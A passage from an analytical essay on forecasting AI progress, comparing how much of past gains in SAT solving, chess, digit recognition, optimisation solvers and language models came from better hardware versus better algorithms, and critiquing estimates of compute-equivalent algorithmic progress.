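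Testing whether a particular method lost the hardware lottery is very hard, because researchers would need to build the chips it never had and then spend years learning to use them. An easier test, which answers part of the question, is to count the operations a method needs instead of the seconds it takes. If it matches its rivals' results with fewer operations but still runs slower on a GPU, the hardware is a plausible cause. If it also needs more operations, better chips might narrow the gap, but the lottery can't explain all of it.

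### Remembering the failures

Neural networks transformed the field after AlexNet, which came about 26 years after the 1986 backpropagation paper. This story is true and often repeated, but it is a misleading guide to the next neglected method. People don't talk about the approaches that failed to improve with faster machines, and most of those approaches have no written history.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that in the 1980s there were twenty approaches whose supporters blamed slow computers, and that one of them eventually succeeded. These numbers are only an illustration, because nobody has made a proper count. With no other information, a forecaster should give each approach a 5 per cent chance of success. Now suppose that a sound method passes any one of the four checks 80 per cent of the time and an unsound one 20 per cent of the time. Passing one check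 multiplies the odds by four, from 1:19 to 4:19, which is a probability of about 17 per cent. Passing two raises it to about 46 per cent, provided that the checks are independent. Genetic programming convincingly passed one check, so a forecaster in 2005 would have been right to take it seriously but not to bet on its success.

The true rate could also be higher than one in twenty, because, as Hooker points out, some ideas we now call failures may be successes that haven't yet had suitable hardware. In 2005, for example, most researchers would have counted neural networks as failures.

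## Running old programs on new machines and new programs on old ones

When an old program still exists, a forecaster can test directly whether it failed for lack of hardware, by running it on a modern computer. If slow machines were the only problem, it should now do about as well as modern programs do. The reverse test is to run a modern program on an old computer, which shows how much its ideas would have been worth at the time. A time-leap experiment combines the two tests with the ordinary pairings, so it has four cells:

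| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| **Old program** | what people achieved then | what better hardware adds by itself |
| **New program** | what better methods add by themselves | what people achieve now |

Most estimates of the two contributions come from historical records instead. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* summarises a 2013 survey by Katja Grace of six fields, including chess, Go and the factoring of large numbers. She found that gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 per cent as large as gains from better hardware. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) attributes 49 to 94 per cent of the improvement in fields including chess, weather prediction and oil exploration to computing power. Such figures assume that progress divides into a hardware share and a software share, though the experiments suggest that it often doesn't.

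### Logic puzzles in 1999 and 2019

The clearest time-leap experiment uses the satisfiability problem, or SAT. A SAT problem is a logical formula built from statements that can each be true or false. The task is to find a combination of values that makes the whole formula true, or to show that none exists. Engineers use programs called SAT solvers to check computer chip designs. A formula with 100 statements has about $10^{30}$ combinations, too many for a solver to try them all. Early solvers guessed a value for a statement, followed its consequences, and backed up when they reached a contradiction. Since the late 1990s, the leading solvers have also worked out what caused each contradiction and added a rule to prevent it from recurring.

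Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on a 1999 computer and a 2019 computer. Each solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 problems. The best solver in each cell solved this many:

| | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| **Best old solver** | 73 | 93 |
| **Best new solver** | 106 | 195 |

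The new machine by itself added 20 problems and the new software by itself added 33, which makes 53. Together they added 122. The other 69 problems needed both improvements, so neither hardware nor software can claim them. Hardware's share of the progress therefore depends on which upgrade comes first:

$$\frac{93-73}{122} \approx 16\% \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{195-106}{122} \approx 73\%$$

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) cites this experiment as a sign that better algorithms have mattered as much as better hardware. That is a fair reading of the results from upgrading only the solvers (106 problems solved) or only the hardware (93), but it leaves out more than half of the gain and would mislead a forecaster. Somebody in 1999 who perfectly foresaw the computers of 2019 but assumed the same solvers would have predicted 93 problems instead of 195, and somebody who foresaw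 only the solvers would have predicted 106.

The best solver in these figures differs from cell to cell. Grasp, from 1996, was the best old solver on the old machine, with 73 problems, but it solved only 76 on the new one. Siege, from 2003, went from 37 to 93. The gain of 20 therefore compares two different programs. Averaging across solvers avoids this problem, and the pattern remains. The new machine added 27 problems for the average old solver and 97 for the average new one. Fichte and colleagues also counted the problems that at least one solver in each group could solve. The new machine raised that count from 87 to 124 for the old group and from 124 to 198 for the new group. Each upgrade alone added 37 problems and the two together added 111, so the remaining 37, a third of the gain, required both. The true interaction could be larger, because 198 is almost the maximum score.

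The choice of problems also affects the result. Fichte and colleagues rejected one collection because a modern solver finished nearly everything in it within a second, and rejected many recent competition problems because they were too big for the old computer. On much easier problems than those they chose, all four scores would be near the maximum, and on much harder ones only the new solvers on the new machine would score at all. They also limited every solver to 512 megabytes of memory and excluded solvers that use several processors at once, since the old machine could not have supported them. These restrictions keep the comparison fair but leave out some of the gains from twenty years of hardware progress.

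Some of the best evidence that hardware and method interact comes from a side test of solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote in a uniform style to represent different periods. His version of the early guess-and-back-up method solved 6 problems on the old machine and 4 on the new one, so the faster computer did not help. When a second program simplified each formula first, the same method solved 4 problems on the old machine and 45 on the new one. His solver that learns from contradictions went from 31 to 98.

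### Kasparov's level on a 1994 desktop

*Measuring hardware overhang*, by the LessWrong user hippke, first estimates how well a new chess program would play on an old machine. He restricted how many positions Stockfish 8, one of the strongest chess programs, could search. He then estimated its Elo rating at each speed from about 10,000 games against slower copies of itself and older programs. Elo is the standard measure of chess strength, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 per cent. Stockfish's rating fell to 2850, Kasparov's level, at 68 MIPS. A desktop computer with a 486 processor managed about 70 MIPS in 1994, three years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

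Moravec had estimated Deep Blue's speed at about 3 million MIPS, over 40,000 times as fast. Much of this difference reflects better software, although Moravec's figure was a rough conversion from special-purpose chips. The result favours McCarthy's reading of Deep Blue over Moravec's.

In 2021 hippke repeated the test in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, this time counting the positions that Stockfish searched per second on real processors instead of relying on MIPS. He now concluded that Stockfish would have reached Kasparov's level on the hardware of 1997. Ordinary desktop programs reached it in about 2006, so on this estimate better software could have brought the date forward by roughly ten years. The date is uncertain, because his figures would also fit an earlier one. They imply that Stockfish needs to search about 80,000 positions a move to play at Kasparov's level,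 and he lists a 1995 Pentium that could search that many in 13 seconds. The comparison also assumes that computer and human ratings are on the same scale, since the slowed-down Stockfish played other programs, not grandmasters.

Someone in 1994 could have run Stockfish but probably could not have developed it. Its developers test changes by playing many fast games, often about 30 seconds each. A thousand of these, played one after another, take a little over eight hours. The 2021 processor on hippke's list searches about 71 million positions a second and the 1995 Pentium searches 6,200, so the same testing would have taken about 11 years on the Pentium. The experiment counts Stockfish's refinements as software, but Stockfish's developers needed modern hardware to find them.

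This matters even more for programs that learn. In a discussion of a similar test, one commenter pointed out that KataGo, a Go program built on a neural network, plays at a strong amateur level on a single processor core with almost no search. Older programs can't match that even on large clusters. But the network first had to be trained, which would have been hopeless on the computers of twenty years earlier. If a time-leap experiment measured only run-time compute, KataGo's advantage would look like purely better software, though it also depended on the hardware used for training.

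### Software that suits bigger machines

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised a related problem in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021). Programmers write for the machines they have, so a new program may be better in general or just better suited to a fast computer. He offered prizes of $1,000 to $10,000 for experiments that would separate the two effects.

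Christiano proposed two matches. The first measures how little compute the new program needs to beat the old program running on the old hardware. This shows how much the software improved at the job the old program was designed for. The second measures how much compute the old program needs to catch up with the new program running on the new hardware, and the result includes adaptation as well. If the new program could win with 1 per cent of the old hardware, but the old one needed 10,000 times the new hardware, then software improved by a factor of 100 at the old job and adaptation accounts for another factor of 100.

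*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (hippke, 2021) compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much compute to match the newer one. The newer version matched the older one with about a twenty-seventh of the compute, though hippke played only ten games to check this. The two factors are nearly equal, which suggests that very little of Stockfish's improvement over those eight years was adaptation to newer machines.

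Over a longer period, the answer depends heavily on the level of play. An estimate based on hippke's graphs is that modern software needs about 50 times less compute to play at the level that won the 1995 world computer championship. The difference was larger for Rebel 6, a strong program of the mid-1990s. With 21 seconds a move on a modern processor, Rebel was about as strong as Stockfish 13 with 0.026 seconds, a factor of 800. In 1,911 games against Stockfish with equal time on the same modern machine, Rebel drew 18 and won none. Nobody has established how much compute Rebel would need to win such a match, and the amount may be wildly impractical.

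The reason is that extra searching improves a program's rating less and less. In hippke's measurements, doubling Stockfish 8's search from 4,300 positions per move to 8,500 raised its rating by 335 points, while doubling it from 8.7 million to 17.5 million raised the rating by 14. An old program on a new machine soon reaches the point where even a hundred times more compute adds little. At the old rate of hardware improvement, it would then take decades to match the gain that a better program can provide immediately.

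Rebel's rating on a 1994 computer was 2415, and Stockfish 13's on a modern one was 3630. Moving Rebel to the modern machine closed 274 points of this gap, or 23 per cent. This is hardware's share when the hardware is upgraded before the software, and the SAT results show why the order matters. Stockfish 8 gains about 430 points from the same increase in positions searched, nearly 200-fold. If Stockfish 13 gains a similar amount, hardware's share would be roughly 35 per cent when the software is upgraded first. For the shorter gap between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13, hippke estimated hardware's share at about 50 per cent, and he concluded that a fixed percentage is "not a good answer".

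### A digit reader from 1989

The neural network that LeCun and his colleagues trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits gives forecasters a test closer to modern AI. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt it in 2022. The original network had fewer than 10,000 adjustable weights, learned from 7,291 small images, and took three days to train on a workstation. Karpathy's laptop repeated the training in about 90 seconds.

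Karpathy's version made 82 errors on 2,007 test images. LeCun's team had reported 102, but the difference probably means little, because the original images are lost and Karpathy had to reconstruct a similar set from a later collection. For this program and data, a 3,000-fold increase in speed saved a great deal of waiting time but barely improved accuracy. Karpathy found that training the original design for longer gave no substantial improvement.

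He then tried modern training methods and a larger set of images, separately and together:

| Errors on 2,007 test images | 7,291 training images | 50,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| **1989 method** | 82 | 54 |
| **With modern ideas** | 32 | 24 |

The 1989 network memorised its training images instead of learning what digits look like in general. Changing how the program scores its mistakes made this worse at first, and the network got every training image right but made 87 test errors. A newer way of adjusting the weights cut the errors to 72, and shifting the images by up to one pixel to create extra examples cut them to 43. Dropout and rectified linear units, two of the changes that had helped AlexNet, cut them to 32. Karpathy attributes most of that last gain to dropout. Rectified linear units did little by themselves, which makes sense because error signals don't have far to travel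 in a network with only four layers.

In this experiment the gains overlap. Better methods removed 50 errors and more data removed 28, but together they removed only 58. Shifted images and dropout partly duplicate the effect of extra data, since all three discourage memorising. The overlap nearly disappears if the gains are measured as proportions. Better methods cut the errors to 39 per cent of the original number and more data cut them to 66 per cent. If these proportional effects were independent, both together would leave 21 errors, close to the actual 24. The SAT interaction remains on this measure, since multiplying the proportional gains predicts 135 solved problems, far short of the actual 195.

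All the modern ideas could have run on the 1989 workstation. Training would have taken almost 12 days instead of three, and the finished network would have classified digits just as fast as before. So missing methods limited the 1989 network more than slow hardware did. But Karpathy already knew which ideas to try, and he got each result within minutes instead of days.

Karpathy then tried other changes, including a tiny version of the transformer, without getting substantially better results. He expected further progress to require a bigger network and therefore a bigger computer. Several important inventions since 1989 help mainly in networks far larger than this one, so testing them on the 1989 design makes them look worthless. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) investigates the same dependence on size in language models.

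People could reasonably disagree about whether the old theory was sound, because they may define it differently. Karpathy remarked that little had changed in 33 years at the broadest level, because researchers still train layers of simple units by backpropagation. Somebody who counts that general method as the theory can say that it was sound in 1989 and needed bigger machines, more data and some adjustments, but the exact program failed even on a modern laptop. Supporters of a neglected method should therefore state in advance which changes they would still count as the same method. Otherwise they can claim any later success for it.

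### Problems that old programs never finish

Airlines, factories and power companies use mixed-integer programming to make plans with the lowest cost or the highest profit. Some quantities in these plans, such as the number of aircraft, must be whole numbers. This makes the problems much harder to solve than those in ordinary linear programming, which allows any fraction. Programs for solving both kinds of problem have long been sold commercially, so researchers can still find and compare old versions.

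*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compares old and new programs on the same modern computer. On problems that both could solve, the new programs were about nine times faster at linear programming and 50 times faster at mixed-integer programming. Unchanged code ran about 20 times faster on a modern processor than on an old Pentium III. Multiplying the software and hardware gains gives a total speed-up of about 180 times for linear programming and 1,000 times for mixed-integer programming.

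That multiplication assumes that faster hardware helps new programs as much as it helps old ones. Koch and colleagues couldn't check this properly because no modern version would run on the old computer, which left one of the four cells empty. Faster hardware might even help new programs less. Mixed-integer solvers split a problem into branches, and most of the new methods reduce the number of branches. Recent hardware progress has come largely from adding processor cores, which help most when there are many branches to explore at once.

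The factor of 50 also leaves out the hardest problems. The old programs could not solve 149 of the 240 problems in a standard set within 24 hours, even on the modern computer. The new programs solved these in a typical time of 104 seconds. Nobody can calculate a speed-up for these problems, because nobody knows how long the old programs would have taken. Assuming that they would have finished exactly at the time limit gives a figure that depends on the limit. The new programs appear 37 times faster with a limit of one hour and 335 times faster with a limit of 24 hours. Counting each failure as a hundred times the limit raises the figure to 8,125. Koch and colleagues point out that they could have made the figure as large as they liked.

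Large headline figures for software progress deserve suspicion for this reason. Mittelmann, in *Benchmarking Optimization Software*, a talk updated in 2026, gives the historic speed-up of mixed-integer programming as a factor of a trillion. That may be a reasonable summary of a long history, but using it as a rate of progress is risky without knowing how the calculation treats problems that the old programs never solved.

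More hardware would not have let the old programs solve many more problems. Only 14 of the problems that Koch and colleagues tested took the old programs between two and 24 hours. Twelve times as much computing time therefore solved only 14 more, which suggests that another twelvefold increase would not have made much difference to the 149. According to Koch and colleagues, new algorithms are almost always responsible when a mixed-integer problem goes from unsolvable to solvable. Hardware and algorithms then both reduce the time it takes to solve, and once the problem is easy, further gains come mostly from hardware.

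### Tasks without a new program to test

For AGI, forecasters can fill in only the top row of the time-leap table. They can run existing programs on existing machines and, if a program still fails, conclude that today's hardware is not enough for that program. Nobody has a program that would succeed, so forecasters can't test one on any machine. Every measured gain from better software therefore concerns a task that programs can already do. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), for example, measures progress in image recognition since AlexNet, which had already shown that its level of accuracy was possible.

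The tasks people have measured are also an unusual selection, because these comparisons require decades of records and old programs that still run, which favours tasks on which progress was steady. One critic of Christiano's proposal argued that chess programs improved by accumulating small tricks, whereas on some other tasks a single discovery has made an impossible problem easy. The selection can also exaggerate the importance of software. AI Impacts notes that mixed-integer programming drew attention partly because its algorithms had improved so much, and that progress on other optimisation problems was less consistent.

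A forecaster could still borrow a rate from these fields and assume, for instance, that better software will reduce the computation needed by a factor of 50 every twenty years. This is a plausible guess for an existing ability, but it may not help predict when a new ability will appear. In linear programming, for example, somebody published a problem in January 2008 with about 29 million variables, which no program could then solve. By April 2009 Christian Bliek had solved it in a run that took 139 days. About ten years later, better programs and a larger computer solved it in 16.5 hours, about 200 times faster. In 2008, a forecaster had no running time to apply such a rate to.

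## Expressing better ideas as an amount of computing power

A forecaster who wants a date needs some way to combine better methods with better machines, and the usual way is to price the methods in compute. If a new method gets the same result as an old one with a third of the compute, it is worth as much as a threefold increase in compute. This factor is called the compute-equivalent gain. Most forecasters have treated it as a single number. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define it as a function $f(C)$, because it may depend on the size of the training run. Training with the new method and compute

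$$\frac{C}{f(C)}$$

gives the same performance as training with the old method and compute $C$. If $f(10^{20}) = 50$, the new method needs only $2 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP to match an old-method run of $10^{20}$ FLOP.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better methods since some base year. A run of $10^{24}$ FLOP with methods ten times as efficient as the base year's therefore counts as $10^{25}$ FLOP. Growth rates multiply in the same way. The compute behind notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, so if better methods also cut the compute needed for the same performance to a third each year, effective compute grows about twelvefold a year and about 280,000-fold in five years. The measure appeals to forecasters because it combines chips, budgets and ideas in a single trend. But the multiplication works only if the gain from better methods is about the same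 at every scale of compute.

### The choice of target

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown published the first well-known estimate for neural networks in 2020. They re-implemented 15 image-recognition networks and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet's 2012 accuracy. By 2019 the amount had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, showed that this rate could vary about tenfold depending on the target accuracy. An old network can reach an easy target with modestly more compute, so newer methods get little credit for the improvement. If the target is hard, the old network might need an enormous amount of compute, and newer methods then get nearly all the credit. Erdil and Besiroglu instead fitted a statistical model to the results of more than 100 published networks and estimated that the compute needed halves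 every nine months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

As in the SAT experiment, the share that each factor gets depends on which upgrade comes first. They therefore used the Shapley value, which averages over every possible order and would give hardware about 45 per cent of the SAT progress. For the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50, a later network, it gives algorithms 65 per cent and compute 35 per cent. From AlexNet to the much larger BiT-L, it gives algorithms 41 per cent, compute 47 per cent and data 12 per cent. Averaging divides credit fairly, but it hides how much of the gain needed both upgrades at once, which a forecaster has to know before changing only one of them.

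### The 22,000-fold estimate for language models

Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues extended this approach to language models in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Their measure of performance was loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next piece of text better. They started from an equation that relates loss $L$ to the number of parameters $N$ and the amount of training text $D$:

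$$L = E + \frac{A}{N_{\text{eff}}^{\,\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\,\beta}}$$

Here $E$ is the loss that no model can remove, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The "effective" values of $N$ and $D$ are the real ones multiplied by a factor that grows by a fixed percentage each year, which represents better methods. Ho and his co-authors fitted the equation to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. Their median estimate was that better methods halve the compute needed every 8.4 months. Over ten years this comes to

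$$2^{120/8.4} \approx 20{,}000$$

and later papers usually give the total for the period as 22,000. The confidence interval for the halving time, 5 to 14 months, sounds fairly narrow until somebody compounds it. Ten years at 14 months gives a factor of about 380, and ten years at 5 months gives about 17 million.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objected that the equation treats every laboratory's methods as equally good in a given year. In reality methods differ, and laboratories decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how well theirs work. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, some of the methods' effect is attributed to the data, and the estimate of progress is too low. If those laboratories use less data because they can stay ahead without it, the estimate is too high. In his simulations,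 a true improvement of 45 per cent a year appeared as 16.5 per cent in the first case and 93 per cent in the second, although he warns against taking the exact numbers seriously.

Whitfill suspects that the 2024 estimate is too high. Experiments that hold the methods fixed put $\beta$, the benefit of extra data, at about 0.37, whereas the historical records gave about 0.04. The calculation divides by $\beta$ to get the rate of progress, so a first correction makes the rate nine times lower. This is far more drastic than dividing 22,000 by nine. The halving time becomes more than six years, and ten years of better methods are then worth a factor of only about three. That looks too small, because the MIT experiments found a gain of about eight even in tiny models. Ho and his co-authors had blamed the low $\beta$ on the size of the models in their data, and Whitfill grants that the two figures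 could differ for many reasons. Still, Ho himself wrote in 2026, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, that the rebuttal was potentially devastating. (Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks trends in AI.)

### Why newer estimates range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year

More recent estimates differ even more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of 38 tests into one scale of ability. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the model that reached each level of ability with the least computing power. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han ran their own training experiments for *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026). The table compares these results with Ho's overall judgement for Epoch AI and the MIT reconstruction described below.

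| Source | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute for the same result |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | text prediction, 2012–2023 | about 3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | 179 models on 38 tests | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) |
| MIRI | models from 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |
| Epoch AI | personal best guess, including later stages of training | 10-fold (80% interval 2 to 50) |
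| Patel and Han | public methods and data, 2019–2025, small runs | 1.57-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | reconstruction for 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, lists three figures that agree much better: the halving every eight months, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's guess of fourfold a year, and a threefold figure that another group derived from the falling prices of open models. Their agreement is weak support for any of them, because the second is a guess and the third is based on prices instead of training compute.

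Some of the spread comes from thin data. Ho and colleagues estimated that frontier models gained 0.297 units of ability a year from better methods alone. To convert this into compute they needed to know how much ability rises with compute when the methods stay the same. They measured that slope, $k$, on three families of Meta's LLaMA models and got an average of 0.168, so the yearly gain is

$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

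Because $k$ is in the exponent, a small change in it has a large effect on the result. The LLaMA 2 models alone imply a gain of about 4-fold a year, and the LLaMA 3.1 models about 20-fold.

Tracking the model that reaches a given level of ability with the least training compute is simpler but even more fragile. xAI released Grok 4 about a month before OpenAI released GPT-5, which performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two points implies that efficiency improves by a factor of $5^{12}$, or about 240 million, per year. Nobody believes this, and MIRI draws its lines through more than two models, but the slope still depends on which compute-heavy model a line starts from. In the LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, its author replied that the compute required also fell 16- to 26-fold a year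 at several levels of ability without models like Grok. His own overall estimate was 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

The estimates also differ in what they count. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's ability with about 3 per cent of the compute used to train the teacher. This is a thirtyfold gain only if the teacher's compute is left out, and it would not have helped anyone train a better teacher. Such savings should be included when estimating how little compute others need to catch up, but mostly not when forecasting when the leading laboratory will reach AGI.

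Most of these estimates describe the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Patel and Han think many of the gains of the past two years came from later stages that use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from its successes. Public records of the compute used in those stages are too sparse to measure a trend.

### Better data counted as better algorithms

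Much of the measured gain may have nothing to do with theory. At tenfold a year, methods would become a million times more efficient in six years, which is about the time between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho points out that the two models' designs don't look different enough to explain such a factor. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that the main change was in the training text. Developers moved from raw web pages to text that they filter heavily or generate with other models. But he thinks real algorithmic advances have recently begun to contribute more.

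Patel and Han tested the idea directly by training models on combinations of published model-building recipes and text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At $10^{19}$ FLOP, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text improved models as much as using 12 times the computing power, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe improved them as much as using 3.7 times the computing power.

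Patel and Han conclude that the gains from the new text and the new recipe are mostly independent, since adding a fixed amount for each explains 88 per cent of the variation in test scores. Measured in compute, though, the gains overlap heavily. Multiplying the 12-fold gain from the text by the 3.7-fold gain from the recipe gives 44. But the 1.57-fold yearly gain they report for both changes together compounds to only about 15 over six years, barely more than the gain from the text alone. A forecaster who multiplied the separate results would overstate the joint gain threefold.

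The experiment probably also understates how much the recipes helped. Patel and Han say that much research on model design aimed to keep very large training runs from breaking down, and a small run that would not have broken down anyway shows no benefit from it. They also suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to absorb poor text along with good. So the ratio of 12 to 3.7 may not hold at the frontier.

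This distinction matters a lot for the two claims in an AGI forecast. If filtering and buying text produced most of the gain, the record is evidence that a well-funded industry improved its training text, and much weaker evidence of how often people discover better theories. The supply of better text could also run short, because most of the collections that Patel and Han compared are selections from the same scrape of the web, and developers can select from it only so many times.

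### The MIT experiments

In a study released in November 2025 and since revised, Gundlach and colleagues looked for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They took a modern transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, reversed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

| Improvement reversed | Gain in compute |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the signals before each layer's main step instead of after it | 1.87 |
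| A newer rule for adjusting weights (AdamW instead of SGD) | 1.67 |
| A newer way to mark each word's position | 1.44 |
| A newer activation function | 1.17 |
| A newer schedule for the size of weight adjustments | under 1.05 |

Even these modest gains overlapped. Reversing four components together, to approximate a 2017 transformer, raised the compute needed by a factor of 1.33, although the separate results multiply to 3.55. Going from an LSTM to a modern transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would run worse there than in a Model T, so testing parts one at a time exaggerates what each contributed.

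Three other changes were hard to test at this size, so their figures come from published work: about 2-fold for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network on each piece of text, about 3-fold for better data, and about 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into pieces. With these included, the total gain at small scale is about 76-fold. The 22,000-fold estimate is about 290 times as large.

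Their explanation for most of the gap is that some gains grow with compute. They trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, subtracted the loss that no model can remove, and found that the remainder fell as a power of compute:

$$L_{\text{LSTM}} \propto C^{-0.067} \qquad L_{\text{transformer}} \propto C^{-0.093}$$

Asking how much compute each needs for the same loss gives the compute-equivalent gain:

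$$f(C) \propto C^{\,1 - 0.067/0.093} \approx C^{\,0.28}$$

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the transformer's advantage by $10^{0.28}$, or about 1.9. The advantage was 7.9-fold at one level of loss and 29-fold at a lower level, which an LSTM needs about a hundred times as much compute to reach. Extending the curves to the training runs of 2017 gives an advantage of about 77-fold. The model approximating the 2017 transformer improved with scale almost as fast as the modern one, so the improvements made after 2017 gave about the same gain at every size tested.

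The other gain that grows with compute came from correcting a mistake. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to spend extra compute mainly on larger models. Under their formula, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers developing a model called Chinchilla found that model size and text should grow at about the same rate. Following the old advice wastes more compute as training runs get larger. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from published formulas and don't know how many developers followed either recipe.

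They then put everything together at the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP:

| Change | Gain | Doublings | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 8.5 | 72% |
| Balancing model size and text | 3.7 | 1.9 | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 11.7 | 100% |

The two changes that depend on scale account for 88 per cent of the reconstructed 3,360-fold gain, measured in logarithms. The 22,000-fold estimate is 6.5 times the reconstructed gain. Better data, better ways of splitting text and many small innovations could all contribute to the difference.

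The total is much less certain than the pattern. Epoch AI objects that the LSTM runs in the study's first version stayed below $10^{17}$ FLOP, so the curve has to extend about 100,000-fold to reach the models of 2023. If the gap between the two exponents is 25 per cent smaller or larger, and the curves still fit the measurements at $10^{16}$ FLOP, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860. Extrapolating from small runs can mislead. Later researchers traced the mistake in Kaplan's advice partly to experiments on models that were too small.

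The LSTM curve may also be shallower than it should be, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and nobody has put comparable effort into LSTMs since. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap or even change its slope. However, they credited mixture-of-experts designs with a constant factor of 2. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which that gain grows with compute, to 7-fold at $10^{22}$ FLOP in one and 20-fold at $10^{20}$ FLOP in the other. If either study is right, the share that depends on scale exceeds 88 per cent.

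### Ideas that pay only on large machines

If $f$ grows with compute, the two factors in effective compute aren't independent. More physical compute raises the first factor directly, and it also raises the second because existing ideas give a larger multiplier at larger scales. On the MIT curves, a tenfold increase in a transformer's physical compute is equivalent to about a 24-fold increase in an LSTM's.

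On these curves, the size of the transformer's advantage depends on which model's training compute is held fixed. A transformer can match an LSTM trained with $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP using about 350 times less compute, but an LSTM would need roughly 3,500 times more compute to match a transformer trained with that amount. Christiano's two proposed chess matches would show the same kind of difference.

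Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if developers keep using one mixture-of-experts transformer design and train it with more compute each year, its compute-equivalent gain grows about 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all against an ordinary transformer. Methods would therefore appear to be improving rapidly when measured against the LSTM, even though the design had not changed.

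Gains that grow with scale also explain how a theory can be available long before it is useful. If the MIT curves are extended far below the data, they meet at about $10^{13}$ FLOP, below which the LSTM is better, though the exact crossing point is unreliable so far from the data. A three-week training run on an early-1990s workstation used about $2 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP. At that size, the transformer's advantage would have been about 25 per cent, too little to notice among the effects of other design choices. This estimate is consistent with Karpathy's failure to improve the 1989 digit reader with a tiny transformer, and it would help to explain why companies ignored the transformer's 1991 relative.

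The same reasoning makes it easier to judge a neglected method. Its supporters can be right that it will win on larger machines even though it loses on small ones, but then the gap should narrow steadily as the runs get bigger. They can check this with a few small experiments of increasing size. If the method trails by the same factor at every size, it will still trail by that factor on a supercomputer.

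If compute stops growing, progress in methods should therefore slow too. Forethought illustrates the size of the effect with figures from the first version of the MIT study. With compute growing as it did, methods became 21,400 times more efficient between 2017 and 2025. At a constant $10^{18}$ FLOP, they became 155 times more efficient, which means efficiency doubled about every 13 months instead of about every 7. Nearly all of that 155-fold gain came from the one-time switch to transformers.

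*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contrasts the usual formula with an extreme alternative. Let $T$ be training compute and $A$ the quality of the algorithms. The usual formula for capability is $A \times T$. The alternative is

$$\min(A, T) \times T$$

With $T = 100$, raising $A$ from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising $A$ further to 1,000 adds nothing until $T$ grows, whereas the usual formula would predict 100,000. In this extreme case, new ideas eventually stop increasing capability if hardware stays fixed. The real world probably lies between the two formulas, but nobody knows where. Ho notes that models had improved over the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains this more naturally than ideas that depend on scale.

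Forethought's analysis also allows for algorithmic progress to be faster than past rates suggest. If each new range of compute makes new ideas worthwhile, larger machines might make more of them worthwhile than earlier machines did. Larger machines would also make those ideas easier to spot. A clumsy transformer built for the first time today would still beat an LSTM by a wide margin, which might not have been true in a small test. A forecaster could reasonably adjust the historical rate of algorithmic progress in either direction, but shouldn't hold it constant while varying the growth of compute.

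### Ideas with no finite equivalent

The compute-equivalent gain assumes that the old method would eventually reach the new result if somebody gave it enough compute. This can fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old method makes errors on 10 per cent of a task, and that $x$ times more compute lowers this to

$$5\% + 5\% \times x^{-0.1}$$

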